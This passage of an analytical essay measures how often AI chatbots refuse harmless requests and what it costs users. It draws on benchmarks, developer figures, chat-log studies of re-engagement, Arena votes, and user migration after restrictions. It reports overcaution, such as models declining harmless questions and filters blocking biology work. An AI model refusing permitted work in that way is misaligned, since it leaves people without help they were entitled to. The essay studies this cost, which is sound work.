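The average refusal rate understates how often the most affected users are refused, as with the pharmacists in the earlier example. A toxicologist's refusal rate could be close to the benchmark's 23.6%.

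Real requests differ from benchmark prompts in tone as well. Miao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *EmoRSS*, took harmless prompts from XSTest, OR-Bench and another benchmark and added a calm sentence ("I feel composed") or a distressed one ("I feel overwhelmed") to the start of each. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, declined 6.25% of the calm versions and 22.91% of the distressed ones. Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate rose less, from 17.19% to 21.35%. Both models are far weaker than Opus 5, so the effect may not be the same size in Opus 5. Still, how upset a person sounds can considerably change the chance that a model answers a harmless question.

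Earlier turns in a conversation can also affect whether a model answers. In a separate experiment, Jordan asked nine models 60 questions such as which advertising agency is the most complacent. When the models had first answered a neutral question on the same topic, their willingness to give an opinion fell by an average of 17.8 percentage points. The benchmark prompts showed no such drop, so there is no simple correction.

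### Rates that developers publish

Many of the refusal rates that developers report come from test prompts, as a benchmark's do, even though developers can see their real traffic, which should give better figures. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, a commentary on an Anthropic model from 2025, reports that Opus 4.5 declined 0.23% of the company's harmless test requests, compared with 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.13% for Opus 4.1. These requests were about potentially sensitive topics, as OR-Bench-Hard's are, yet the rates are dozens of times lower than the 6.2% that Opus 5 declined on OR-Bench-Hard. Differences between the models could explain some of that gap, but I expect the choice of prompts to explain most of it.

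Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 similarly reports that the model "rarely over-refused benign requests" on sensitive topics. The two are the same model with different safeguards, and Anthropic ran this test on Mythos 5.1, which has looser filters and is open only to vetted users. The filters on Fable 5.1, the public version, produce fewer false positives (blocks of requests they weren't meant to stop) than Fable 5's did at launch, but they are still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5. The reported result therefore leaves out the effect of the public version's filters. On OR-Bench-Hard, filters accounted for most of Opus 5's over-refusals.

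Developers sometimes report that a new model over-refuses more than an earlier one. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model was much better than Sonnet 4.6 at refusing malicious requests in cybersecurity-related coding tests, but also over-refused more.

When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, Anthropic gave a figure from actual use. It said the model's safeguards sometimes caught harmless requests and triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*. If sessions average ten messages, a limit of 5% of sessions means 0.5% of messages when each affected session has one block, and 5% when every message in those sessions is blocked. The figure also includes blocks of dangerous requests, so the rate for harmless ones must be lower.

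| Model | What was counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | OR-Bench-Hard prompts, filter and model together | 23.6% |
| Opus 5 | OR-Bench-Hard prompts, model only | 6.2% |
| Opus 4.5 | Anthropic's harmless test requests | 0.23% |
| Fable 5 at launch | Sessions in which a filter triggered, rightly or wrongly | under 5% |
| Opus 5 | All traffic, if 0.1% of it resembles OR-Bench-Hard | 0.024% |

Even the low estimate for Fable 5, 0.5% of messages, is about twenty times the 0.024% calculated for Opus 5. Both figures could be right, because Fable 5 launched with much broader filters, which Anthropic has since narrowed. But the difference could also mean that the assumed share of 0.1% is much too small.

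### Losses that never appear as over-refusals

A model can fail to answer without refusing, for instance by telling an anxious user that their feelings are understandable and then saying nothing about the question. Miao and colleagues had the responses to 128 harmless but distressed requests sorted into direct answers, sympathetic answers, sympathetic deflections and refusals. Llama-3.1-8B deflected or refused 30 of the 128 requests, and Qwen3-8B deflected or refused 18.

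The paper's figures don't let us calculate the number of deflections by subtracting refusals from unanswered requests. Qwen's 18 unanswered requests are 14% of the total, but its refusal rate for distressed requests was 23%, so the two counts must have used different standards. Deflections do occur, and a search for refusals can miss them, but we don't know how common they are. Jordan's rule also leaves out a related loss, because it doesn't count an answer as a refusal if both judges called it "partial."

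Some restrictions deliberately make answers worse. A comment in Hacker News' *System Card* thread quotes Anthropic's launch document for Fable 5, which describes measures, invisible to users, that made the model less effective at helping to build advanced language models. A benchmark that counts refusals would miss these measures because the model would still answer, though less well. By September 2026, Anthropic's support page for Opus 5 listed requests for this kind of help among those that a filter stops or reroutes.

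People who expect a refusal may also stop asking. Suppose that 1,000 chemists each send a chatbot ten harmless requests a day and it declines half of them. If 900 of the chemists stop using it, daily refusals fall from 5,000 to 500, and the chatbot's over-refusal rate across all users falls too. The chemists are no better off, and those who found no substitute are worse off. A falling rate in live traffic can therefore mean that the filter has improved or that the people it frustrated have left. A fixed benchmark doesn't have this problem, which is a good reason to track both.

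The largest omission is probably the refusals that a developer intends. Refusing a harmful request counts as a success on the benchmark, and Jordan's six models refused between 60% and 98% of the requests in three sets of harmful prompts. Nobody would want to count most of those refusals as a loss of usefulness. But a developer can also rule out things that many people want for good reasons. By OpenAI's standards, ChatGPT is not making a mistake when it refuses to write erotica for adults, even if those adults would have paid a lot for it.

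Biology is a clearer case because the developer describes the loss. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. After an update in August, requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, so Fable 5 wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development. Sending a virologist's request to the weaker model isn't a false positive, because Anthropic built the filter to do that, so the filter could in principle have a false-positive rate of zero and still shut out the whole profession.

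The definition of "false positive" also varies. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company deliberately sets its filters to block some requests it knows are probably harmless, so that dangerous ones are less likely to get through. Anthropic calls this a safety margin and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. The document counts the harmless requests blocked by this margin as false positives. The September system card defines false positives as uses that the filter isn't intended to block, which on a strict reading would exclude those requests. Comparing two published rates therefore requires checking which definition each one uses.

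Some restrictions keep people from making a request at all. An ordinary subscriber can't send Mythos 5.1 a question, and a Chinese company without an export licence for Nvidia's chips can't buy them. With no requests to count, the over-refusal rate is undefined in both cases, and recording it as zero would be wrong.

### When a low rate means a cheap restriction

The invented chatbot shows how much we can conclude from a rate. If it wrongly refused 2,360 requests a day, each worth $4, and users recovered none of that value, they would lose $3.4 million a year. That is 0.7% of the chatbot's $500 million revenue, which is under the 1% threshold even though every other assumption was chosen to make the loss large. Adding the refusals of ordinary requests brings the loss to 0.98%, so the wrong refusals would still count as cheap, but only just.

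If 1% of requests resembled the benchmark's, the same calculation would give 6.9% of revenue at $4 per request and 0.7% at $0.40, so the verdict would be "undetermined". Leaving ordinary requests aside, the earlier verdict holds at $4 only if the share stays below about 0.15%. The most useful thing a developer could publish is therefore the share of its traffic that touches on sensitive topics, along with a hand-checked sample of what its filters blocked, rather than another benchmark score. A high refusal rate on a benchmark also doesn't show that a restriction makes a model much less useful. Haiku 4.5 declined 45.2% of FalseReject, but its users might hardly notice if they never ask such things.

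A good measurement of wrong refusals is enough to estimate lost usefulness only for restrictions that reduce it mostly by mistake. A filter against instructions for making nerve gas is one example. Very few paying customers want the instructions, so most of the loss falls on chemistry students and novelists whom the filter blocks by accident. A low rate of wrong refusals in live traffic is strong evidence that users lose little, provided the rate covers every layer and the students and novelists haven't given up asking. With the rule against erotica, most of the loss comes from refusals that work as intended. OpenAI could bring its over-refusal rate down to zero without reducing that loss, so an estimate would have to start from how many adults wanted the feature and what it was worth to them.

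## How users react when a model refuses

An over-refusal rate measures how often a model declines requests, but not what users do next. Some reword the request, some drop it and some close the chat. The number who give up is evidence of how much the refusal mattered to them, and it includes people who met refusals the developer intended as well as mistaken ones.

*RAW* (Kireyev, 2026), short for "refusal aversion in the wild", uses existing chat logs to measure how users react to refusals. A company could instead run a randomized experiment in which its chatbot refuses half of a set of risky requests and answers the other half, but it would have to answer requests it considers dangerous. A business that rents its model from another company can't change what the model refuses.

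### The same prompt, refused and answered

Chatbots generate text partly at random, so a model can refuse a prompt in one conversation and answer it in another. For example, ten conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, opened with the same request for an episode of *Encanto* in which the heroine hypnotizes her cousin into acting like a dog. The model refused nine times and answered once. If chance alone determined which users got a refusal and which got an answer, any systematic difference in what they did next is an effect of the refusal.

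Kireyev applied this idea to two public collections of conversations. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a 2023 demonstration site where visitors tried various models, and WildChat comes from a free chatbot that ran on OpenAI's models. The analysis covers English conversations whose first message scored above 0.01 on OpenAI's moderation tool, which rates how harmful a text looks. Ordinary messages score almost zero, so even this low threshold selects a "risky pool" where refusals are common.

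Kireyev estimates how a refusal in the model's first reply affects re-engagement, meaning whether the user sends another message, even an empty one. An AI judge decided which replies were refusals. The estimate is the average effect across the conversations that the model actually refused.

Matching is one way to estimate how much refusals reduce re-engagement. A program converts each first message into a list of 1,024 numbers, so that messages with similar meanings get similar lists. It then pairs each refused conversation with an answered one whose first message and moderation score were nearly the same. If 10 of 100 refused users continue and 18 of the 100 answered users matched with them do, the estimate is that refusals reduced re-engagement by 8 percentage points. Matching is easy to understand but wastes data, because it drops every refusal without a close match. For the original GPT-4,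 it produced 330 pairs from 884 refusals.

Kireyev's main estimates therefore come from a "doubly robust" method, which uses every conversation in the pool:

1. Predict from the first message how likely the model was to refuse. Call this probability e.
2. Predict how likely the user was to continue if the model answered. Call this m.
3. For each refused conversation, subtract m from what happened (1 if the user continued, 0 if not). In one of the refused *Encanto* conversations, m was 0.293 and the user left, which gives −0.293.
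4. Do the same for the answered conversations, to see how far off the predictions in step 2 were, and correct for the error. Conversations that the model was likely to refuse get more weight, because they most resemble the refused ones.

With Y for what the user did, the whole calculation is:

**effect = [sum of (Y − m) over refused conversations − sum of e/(1 − e) × (Y − m) over answered ones] ÷ number of refused conversations**

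In the *Encanto* conversation that the model answered, e was 0.497, m was 0.371, and the user left anyway. That adds 0.367 to the sum, which more than cancels the −0.293. (The two values of m differ, although the prompts were identical, because Kireyev makes each prediction with a model that wasn't trained on that conversation.) When a user leaves after getting an answer, it is a sign that people with this kind of request tend to leave, and the correction keeps the method from attributing that tendency to the refusal.

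The method is called doubly robust because, with enough data, the result is right if either set of predictions is right. It doesn't correct for a hidden factor that affects both the refusal and the user's next move. For example, people who are only testing the model's limits might use a phrase that makes refusal more likely, and they might also tend to leave after one message. If the 1,024 numbers don't capture that phrase, the result would count departures that would have happened anyway as effects of the refusal.

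A sensitivity check estimates how strong such a factor would have to be. For the original GPT-4, the factor would have to multiply the odds of refusal between matched conversations by about 6.3 before the measured loss could plausibly be due to chance. Kireyev treats a figure of 3 or more as strong, and six of the 13 main estimates reach 3. But two of those six show no clear loss under the doubly robust method, so only four of the seven clear losses in the table below reach 3.

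Chance also plays a smaller part than the *Encanto* example suggests. Given one refused and one answered prompt from the WildChat pools, a program using only the prompts could identify the refused one 88% to 95% of the time. The estimates for those pools therefore depend heavily on how accurate the predictions are.

### Clear losses in seven cases out of thirteen

Kireyev studied 15 models in 19 combinations of model and conversation pool, of which 13 had enough data for a precise estimate. The table shows the change in re-engagement caused by a refusal, in percentage points. Kireyev drew the "WildChat, risky" sample entirely from messages above the moderation threshold. For "WildChat, general", Kireyev sampled ordinary traffic first and then kept the messages above the threshold.

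| Model | Pool | Change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | WildChat, risky | −17.4 | −28.3 to −6.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | WildChat, risky | −13.4 | −19.7 to −7.1 |
| Vicuna-33b | LMSYS | −11.9 | −16.0 to −7.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (January 2024) | WildChat, risky | −9.8 | −14.8 to −4.9 |
| GPT-4o | WildChat, general | −7.6 | −12.6 to −2.7 |
| Vicuna-13b | LMSYS | −7.1 | −12.7 to −1.4 |
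| GPT-4o | WildChat, risky | −2.9 | −4.4 to −1.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | WildChat, risky | −4.9 | −11.5 to +1.8 |
| Koala-13b | LMSYS | −3.1 | −6.4 to +0.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | WildChat, general | −1.0 | −2.4 to +0.4 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | WildChat, risky | −0.2 | −0.7 to +0.3 |
| Llama-13b | LMSYS | +0.3 | −1.2 to +1.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | WildChat, risky | +8.2 | −5.9 to +22.2 |

In the first seven rows, the whole interval is below zero, so refusals clearly drove some users away. The other six intervals include zero. The one for GPT-4.1 mini nearly rules out a loss of more than one point, but the one for GPT-4o mini on the risky pool is compatible with a loss of 11 points.

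The losses in percentage points understate the effect of refusals, because most users of these sites leave after one message however the model responds. Kireyev's figures for GPT-4o on general traffic imply that about 18% of refused users would have continued if the model had answered, and that 10.5% did continue. The loss of 7.6 points is therefore about 42% of the users who would have continued.

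Comparing refused and answered conversations without adjustment would have exaggerated some of the losses. Users of Koala-13b, a small open-weight model, continued 21 percentage points less often after a refusal than after an answer, but the adjusted loss is only 3.1 points. The raw gap is larger because people who send risky prompts get most of the refusals and tend to leave early even when the model answers. A company that estimates its filter's effect from a raw drop in engagement risks the same mistake.

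The same version of GPT-4o lost 7.6 points in one pool and 2.9 in the other, which shows that the loss depends on who is asking as well as on the model. Some of the difference may be chance, because the two intervals overlap.

These figures come from conversations held between April 2023 and July 2025 and don't describe any current product. Kireyev also warns that both sites attracted enthusiasts and testers, so the effect sizes shouldn't be applied to consumer chatbots. Any company could run the method on its own logs for about $0.30 per 1,000 conversations.

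### Staying in the chat to try again

Users who continue after a refusal may still be dissatisfied. Kireyev used an AI judge to sort the messages that users sent after refusals in the 13 main cases. Of the non-empty messages, 58% repeated or reworded the refused request, and another 20% tried to trick or pressure the model into answering. Only about 10% moved on to a new topic.

Retries explain why GPT-3.5 Turbo users seemed to continue more often after a refusal. Of the messages they sent after refusals, 41% were empty. Sending an empty message made the model try again, and it frequently produced what it had just refused. When Kireyev compared only conversations from different users, the apparent increase in continuation shrank from 7.0 points (by matching) to 1.9, which is indistinguishable from zero. A small or even positive effect on continuation can therefore mean that users badly want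 the answer and keep trying to get it.

Counting abandoned conversations can also overstate the loss from refusals. One person, identified by IP address, asked GPT-4 Turbo the same question about a Second World War game twice in a month. The user abandoned the conversation in which the model refused and continued the one in which it answered. If the refusal came first, the user got an answer by opening a new chat, but the abandoned conversation still counts as a loss. Such cases could be common, since 77% to 84% of the matched pairs in the three largest WildChat pools consisted of two conversations from the same address.

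Requiring each pair to come from two different users raised the matched estimate for the November 2023 GPT-4 Turbo from 11.9 points lost to 27.6. The larger figure isn't necessarily better, because the prompts in those pairs were less alike, but a change that large is a reason not to rely on the exact numbers. The evidence that refusals drive away some of this model's users is much stronger than the evidence for how many leave.

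### Votes against refusals

Users of Chatbot Arena, a public website, type a prompt, see answers from two models side by side, and vote for one or declare a tie. Pasch (2025) analysed 49,938 of these comparisons in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*. A classifier trained on 3,500 hand-labelled answers separated "ethical" refusals, made for safety, legal or moral reasons, from "technical" ones, such as a model's statement that it can't look up today's gold price.

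Ordinary answers won 36% of their comparisons, technical refusals 16% and ethical refusals 8%. Ethical refusals won only 4% of their comparisons against ordinary answers. Users seem to mind a refusal on ethical grounds more than one based on inability, although the two also follow different types of request.

OpenAI's moderation tool did not flag 70% of the prompts that drew ethical refusals. Many of the unflagged prompts were low-stakes requests, such as for jokes or ways to cheat in a video game. Refusals received 7% of the votes on unflagged prompts and 11% on flagged ones. Even on prompts about illegal activity, they received only 15%.

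Arena votes record which answer a user prefers but not how strongly, so a 4% win rate for refusals may overstate the harm to a company that keeps a refusal rule. Someone who would pay a cent for the better answer gets one vote, as does someone who would pay $100. Arena users also see the rival's answer for free, next to the refusal, whereas a ChatGPT subscriber has to look for one. The votes therefore come closest to showing how users would choose if switching took no money or effort.

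Refusals are also rare, with ethical refusals making up 2.7% of the answers in Pasch's data. *User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) uses votes from the same site to model the choice between chatbots as a market. In this model, proprietary chatbots refuse more often but give better answers and keep larger market shares, while weaker open-source chatbots compete for risky prompts.

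### Ratings, and the wording of a refusal

Some of the lost usefulness comes from how a model refuses. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) collected 3,840 sets of ratings of prepared chatbot replies from 480 people. Participants read a question and a motive for asking it, such as compiling jokes for a coffee-table book or finding jokes to offend people with, then rated the reply as if they had asked the question themselves. The table gives the average ratings implied by the paper's regression, on a scale from 1 to 7.

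| Reply | Satisfaction | Would keep using the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Vague partial answer | 4.1 | 4.3 |
| Refusal with a reason | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| Refusal with an alternative | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Bare refusal | 2.1 | 2.5 |

In the partial answers, the chatbot gave general information but left out anything a user could act on, without saying that it was holding something back. Zheng and colleagues recommend these answers as the best way to refuse. They annoy people less, but they may not reduce the loss of usefulness by as much as the ratings suggest. Users who get a vague answer may not realize that there was more to get, so they may not try another chatbot as they could after an open refusal. Ratings could then improve while users recover a smaller share of the lost value elsewhere.

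The experiment probably overstates how much people resent real refusals. Its questions included how vaccines work and the benefits of a balanced diet, and a chatbot that declines to answer those looks broken. But the participants were playing a role and didn't need the answers, so they had little to lose from a refusal.

Another experiment casts doubt on the last column of the table. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, gave each of 599 people 18 questions with answers. Depending on the group, none, two or four of the answers were refusals stating that the system was unable to answer. Participants rated their satisfaction with unexplained refusals at about 1.2 out of 5. They were more satisfied with false answers, even though they recognized them as less accurate than the true ones. A short explanation raised satisfaction with refusals to 1.9 when there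 were two of them, but made no clear difference when there were four.

At the end, participants rated the system as a whole, including whether they intended to use it again. Average ratings did not differ significantly between groups, even between people who had seen no refusals and people who had seen four, though participants with a strong dislike of uncertainty preferred the system that never refused. Zheng and colleagues asked about future use right after each reply, when people had only that reply to judge by. Nahar and colleagues asked after 18 replies, which is closer to how someone decides whether to keep using a product. But half of the answers their system did give were false, so the refusals may not have stood out as its worst fault. Also, none of the refusals were made on safety grounds.

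### Why the measures disagree

Suppose a novelist asks a chatbot for a threatening letter, gets a refusal, rewords the request and receives the letter. She would have voted against the refusal on Chatbot Arena and might have rated it 2 out of 7 in a survey, but in Kireyev's data she counts as a user who stayed. If the chatbot had written the letter at once, she might have copied it and left, and she would count as a user who stopped.

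Each measure captures something different. The vote shows that she prefers the letter to a refusal, the rating shows that the refusal annoyed her, and her second message shows that it didn't make her give up. To estimate how much usefulness was lost, we would need to know how much the delay mattered to her, which none of these measures captures. They can still be checked against one another. For instance, a low rating followed by no change in behaviour suggests either that users lose little or that they have no better alternative.

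Re-engagement may capture little of the loss in usefulness, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000,000 conversations, 2% of them are risky, and it refuses 20% of the risky ones, or 4,000. If each refusal reduces the chance of another message by 7.6 percentage points, as for GPT-4o on general traffic, the chatbot loses about 304 continuations (4,000 × 0.076), or 0.03% of all conversations. With the smallest and largest clear losses in Kireyev's table, it would lose 116 or 696.

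The shares of risky and refused conversations matter even more. In the general WildChat sample, GPT-4o refused a risky first message in 3.6% of all conversations, compared with 0.4% in the example. At the 3.6% rate, a million conversations would lose about 2,760 continuations.

The 304 lost continuations undercount the users who lost something. If 18% of the 4,000 would have continued after an answer, about 3,280 would have left either way, but the refusal meant they left without what they came for. At $0.40 per answer, the value used earlier for the invented chatbot, the 4,000 refused answers were worth $1,600 before any recovery. Pricing only the 304 lost continuations at the same rate gives $122. Lost continuations may be a fair guide to commercial pressure if the company earns money from time spent in the chat, but they are a poor count of the uses that a restriction prevents.

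### Restrictions too strict to measure

Kireyev's method needs conversations in which the model answered a request it usually refuses. Llama-2-13b-chat, which Meta released in 2023, refused in 68% of the conversations in its risky pool. For nearly half the pool, the predicted chance of refusal was above 90%, so Kireyev had almost no answered conversations to compare with those. Kireyev estimated a loss of 24.5 points, with an interval from 12.9 to 36.1, but excluded the estimate as too imprecise.

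Anthropic's Claude-1, which refused 49% of its risky pool, had an even larger estimated loss of 25.1 points, but this was based on only 375 refusals, and the interval ran from a loss of 53.4 to a gain of 3.2. Both estimates shrink, to 18.0 and 12.6, when the calculation leaves out conversations in which a refusal or an answer was almost certain. We therefore can't safely conclude that the strictest models drove away the most users. The 13 precise estimates may not be typical either, because selecting for precision tends to leave out models that refuse a lot.

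Comparing users who were refused with users who got answers is harder when a restriction has no exceptions. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, there would have been hardly any biologists with answers to compare with those it refused. Collecting more logs of blocked questions wouldn't help, because they would contain no answered ones. Refusals by current models may also vary less by chance than those Kireyev studied, since Opus 5 usually declined the same prompt again in Jordan's tests.

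Users' reactions to answers and refusals can be compared mostly in borderline cases, where the model could have either answered or refused. For example, a filter might decide at random whether to block a question about food poisoning, but always block one about engineering a virus. Reactions to the food poisoning question are little help in estimating how useful an answer to the virus question would have been to a virologist. A more permissive competing model could provide the missing answers for comparison, but only if it were otherwise much like the strict one.

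Leaving a conversation is also a much smaller step than cancelling an account. Someone who closes a chat after a refusal may return an hour later with a different question, and WildChat was free, so its users had no subscription to cancel. Kireyev cites a study of a banking chatbot in which a single failed exchange preceded about 45% of long-term abandonments. To estimate the chance that a failure makes a customer leave, we would also need to know how many customers had a failed exchange and stayed.

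## User migration after a restriction

Users who leave a product after a restriction give stronger evidence that they lost something they valued than users who only close a chat. But people join and leave AI products all the time, so an analyst has to separate the departures that the restriction caused from those that would have happened anyway. The procedure has four steps:

1. Find the date when the restriction began, and the date when people first heard about it, since some will leave early.
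2. Find a comparison group that the restriction didn't touch, such as users in another country.
3. Compare how usage changed in the two groups.
4. Find out whether the leavers went to a rival, found a way around the restriction or gave up.

Economists call the comparison in step 3 difference-in-differences:

**effect = (restricted group after − before) − (comparison group after − before)**

Suppose a chatbot stops drafting legal letters for users in one country but still drafts them in a neighboring country. The share of account holders who use the chatbot each week falls from 60% to 57% in the restricted country and rises from 50% to 54% in the neighboring one. The effect is (57 − 60) − (54 − 50), a loss of 7 percentage points. The restricted country's figures alone would show a loss of only 3 points. If a survey found that users accounting for 4 of the 7 points had moved to a rival that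 drafts letters just as well, those users would have recovered most of what they lost. Step 4 provides the "share not recovered elsewhere" in the formula for net cost.

The method assumes that usage in both countries would have changed by the same amount without the restriction. Nobody can observe that, but an analyst can check whether usage in the two countries moved together before the restriction. A placebo test repeats the calculation for a date when nothing happened, and the result should be close to zero.

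A competing product makes a poor comparison group. If 100 people leave ChatGPT for Claude, ChatGPT loses 100 users and Claude gains 100, so subtracting Claude's change from ChatGPT's gives a loss of 200 users, twice the actual number.

### Italy's block on ChatGPT in 2023

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023 over privacy concerns and allowed it back in late April. The block wasn't kept, but the loss of usefulness it caused is unusually easy to study because the block began suddenly and applied to only one country.

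*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared over 8,000 programmers in Italy, Austria and France who used GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. Among those who listed an employer or other organization, the daily chance of releasing a version of a program fell by 1.2 percentage points in Italy relative to the other countries. The average chance was 2.4%, so the block seemed to halve releases. The effect lasted two working days, and broader measures of activity showed no clear change.

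The same paper covers how Italians got around the block. A virtual private network (VPN) can make a user appear to be in another country. On the first working day of the block, Google searches about VPNs in Italy were 52.2 points higher than expected on a 0-to-100 scale. Use of hidden entry points to Tor, a network that conceals users' locations, rose by about 9% over the week.

The halving of releases did not appear in a larger study. Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced their first paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which analyzed over 36,000 GitHub users and added Spain to the comparison group. It measured whether each user produced anything on a given day, which happened 23% of the time. In Italy that share rose by 0.6 percentage points relative to the other countries, with a 95% interval from about −0.9 to +2.1, so a fall of more than 4% in active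 days is unlikely. Placebo tests for a week earlier and for the week before Easter 2022 mostly found no effect, as expected.

After the block on ChatGPT, Italians became about a third less likely to close an "issue", which is a bug report or task on a project's list. But people with newer GitHub accounts became about 10% more likely to produce something during the first two working days. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been giving beginners faulty code that took a long time to fix, or had been distracting them. If so, the block briefly helped some of the users it restricted, although today's models write much better code.

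*Beyond Code* (2025), another difference-in-differences study of the block, found that productivity fell by 8.7% in the first week. This is hard to reconcile with the larger GitHub study. A yes-or-no measure of output would miss programmers who worked every day but wrote less, yet Kreitmeir and Raschky report a similar pattern when they count the work instead. The block seems to have reduced programmers' output by between nothing and a modest fraction of a week's work.

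Both studies treat VPNs as a problem because they make the measured effect smaller, but this is a problem only for estimating gross cost, which ignores recovery. For a programmer who spends ten minutes installing a VPN and then works as before, the net cost is ten minutes. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that runs on OpenAI's technology, also kept working during the block. The studies therefore estimate what programmers lost when they had good ways around a short block, which could be far less than what ChatGPT was worth to them.

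When a restriction ends, analysts can check whether usage recovers, as it should if the restriction was holding it down. They can't do this for a restriction that was kept. If it has applied since the product's launch, they also have no earlier usage to compare against.

### Character.AI's limit on teenagers

Character.AI lets people chat with invented characters. On 29 October 2025, after several lawsuits accused it of endangering children, the company announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). The restriction took full effect on 25 November. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, still listed the restriction in May 2026, so it counts as kept.

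This case is harder to analyse than Italy's because the restriction has no single starting date, although adults on the same service seem to be a natural comparison group. According to Windows Report's *Character.AI to End Open-Ended Chats for Teen Users by November 25*, teenagers were first limited to two hours of chat a day, and the limit was then lowered. A teenager who chatted for five hours a day therefore lost most of that time immediately, before the limit affected anyone who chatted for only half an hour. The "before" period should end on 28 October, because the announcement may have sent some users elsewhere.

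It is also not known exactly who the restricted users are. Newser's *Chatbot's 'Very, Very Bold' Move* (2025) explains that Character.AI estimates age with its own model, based on how people use the service. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) describes questions about how the check would work. A 16-year-old misclassified as an adult keeps chatting and is counted in the comparison group. An adult misclassified as a teenager loses access, and her departure shrinks the comparison group too. Both errors reduce the measured difference between teenagers and adults.

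Counting active accounts would also understate the loss. The company planned to replace chat with tools for making videos, stories and streams, so a teenager who opens the app once a week to make a video would still count as a user. The total time teenagers spend in the app, together with any rise in their use of rival companion chatbots, would show the loss more clearly.

Estimating how many users the limit drove away requires knowing the share of users who were under 18 and the share of those who left. Suppose that 10% of users were under 18 and half of them left (invented figures). Of every 100 original users, five would be gone. If the number of adults grew from 90 to 95 over the same months, the total would still be 100, and the company could truthfully report that its user numbers had held steady. Without real figures for users under 18, the loss in usefulness from this restriction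 is unknown.

### Claude's rise after the Pentagon dispute

Users sometimes move towards the company with the restriction. In late February 2026, Anthropic refused to drop its limits on military uses of Claude, and OpenAI signed its own deal with the Pentagon. Claude rose from sixth most popular free app in Apple's US store on Wednesday, 25 February, to fourth on Thursday and first on Saturday, according to Firstpost. *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Claude's free active users had grown by over 60% since the start of the year and daily sign-ups had quadrupled.

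Some people also left ChatGPT. The app-tracking firm Sensor Tower estimated that US uninstalls rose by 295% from Friday to Saturday (Lee, 2026, *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*). That is almost four times as many, but the number of people depends on how many delete the app on an ordinary day. If one user in 2,000 normally does (an invented figure), about one in 500 did that Saturday.

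Trackers' estimates of Claude's growth vary. Sensor Tower estimated that Claude's US downloads rose 51% that Saturday, according to Tech Digest, while Appfigures estimated 88%, according to Invezz's *ChatGPT uninstalls surge as OpenAI defence deal fuels app backlash* (2026). Chart rank is an even less precise measure. Apptopia (2026), a third tracker, found that ChatGPT still had more daily US downloads than Claude on the weekend when Claude ranked first in Apple's store.

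The dispute explains only part of the rise, because Claude was already growing fast. It was just outside the top 100 at the end of January and spent most of February in the top 20. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that it ranked 42nd before Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements and stayed in the top 10 afterwards. Apptopia attributes Claude's success largely to a better product and to advertising. According to a CNN report carried by KQ2, Anthropic also made it easier to import chats from other chatbots that Friday and gave free users a memory feature on the Monday. Anyone making a simple before-and-after comparison would attribute all of the growth to the dispute.

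Still, advertisements for Claude don't explain why so many people deleted ChatGPT on one day. The dispute probably caused most of the jump in deletions and some of Claude's growth, and many of Claude's new users stayed. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) puts Claude's share of daily users among the seven largest chatbot apps at roughly 4% in February and 10% in March.

The downloads don't measure how much usefulness Anthropic's limits removed. The people who downloaded Claude had no plans to run autonomous weapons with it, so the limits didn't affect their use of it. Anthropic gained commercially from the new users, but that doesn't reduce whatever the military lost. The downloads are evidence against the assumption that customers always move to the product with fewer restrictions. This evidence is imperfect, because OpenAI's Sam Altman claimed that his company's deal had the same core limits.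 Some users may have switched to punish OpenAI for how it behaved, without thinking that Claude was the more restricted product.

### When the number of leavers misleads

In a growing market, a company could lose many users to a restriction while its total user count rises. ChatGPT's share of daily users across the seven apps in Apptopia's data fell from almost 52% to 38.7% in six months, yet its downloads rose by 8% in March. If the total number of daily users across those apps grew by more than about 34% in the same six months, ChatGPT gained daily users despite its falling share. The comparison group corrects for market growth as long as it grows for the same reasons.

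Many people use several chatbots, an average of 2.6 in the survey by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, so a restriction can reduce how much they use one without making them leave it. A novelist might write her sex scenes with Grok because ChatGPT refuses, but keep using ChatGPT for everything else. Counts of messages or hours per person would show some of that lost use, but counts of accounts would not. Downloads can overstate the loss, since someone who installs Claude may go on using ChatGPT as before.

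If every product has the same restriction, users can't avoid it by switching products. A chemistry student whose harmless question is blocked by all the major chatbots has no reason to cancel one and subscribe to another, so her loss won't show up as migration, however large it is. To estimate that loss, an analyst would have to look for other signs, such as students going back to textbooks or running less capable models on their own computers.

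The people who leave may also be worth far more or far less to the company than the average user. Quiroz-Gutierrez puts the value of the Pentagon deal that moved from Anthropic to OpenAI at up to $200 million, which is about what 830,000 subscribers paying $20 a month would bring in over a year. A company that loses 830,000 free users might instead save money on computing power. The loss to users can be just as uneven, since a virologist who leaves over a biology filter may have relied on the model all day, while someone who leaves because it declined to write a joke may barely have used it.

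### Refusal rates and popularity

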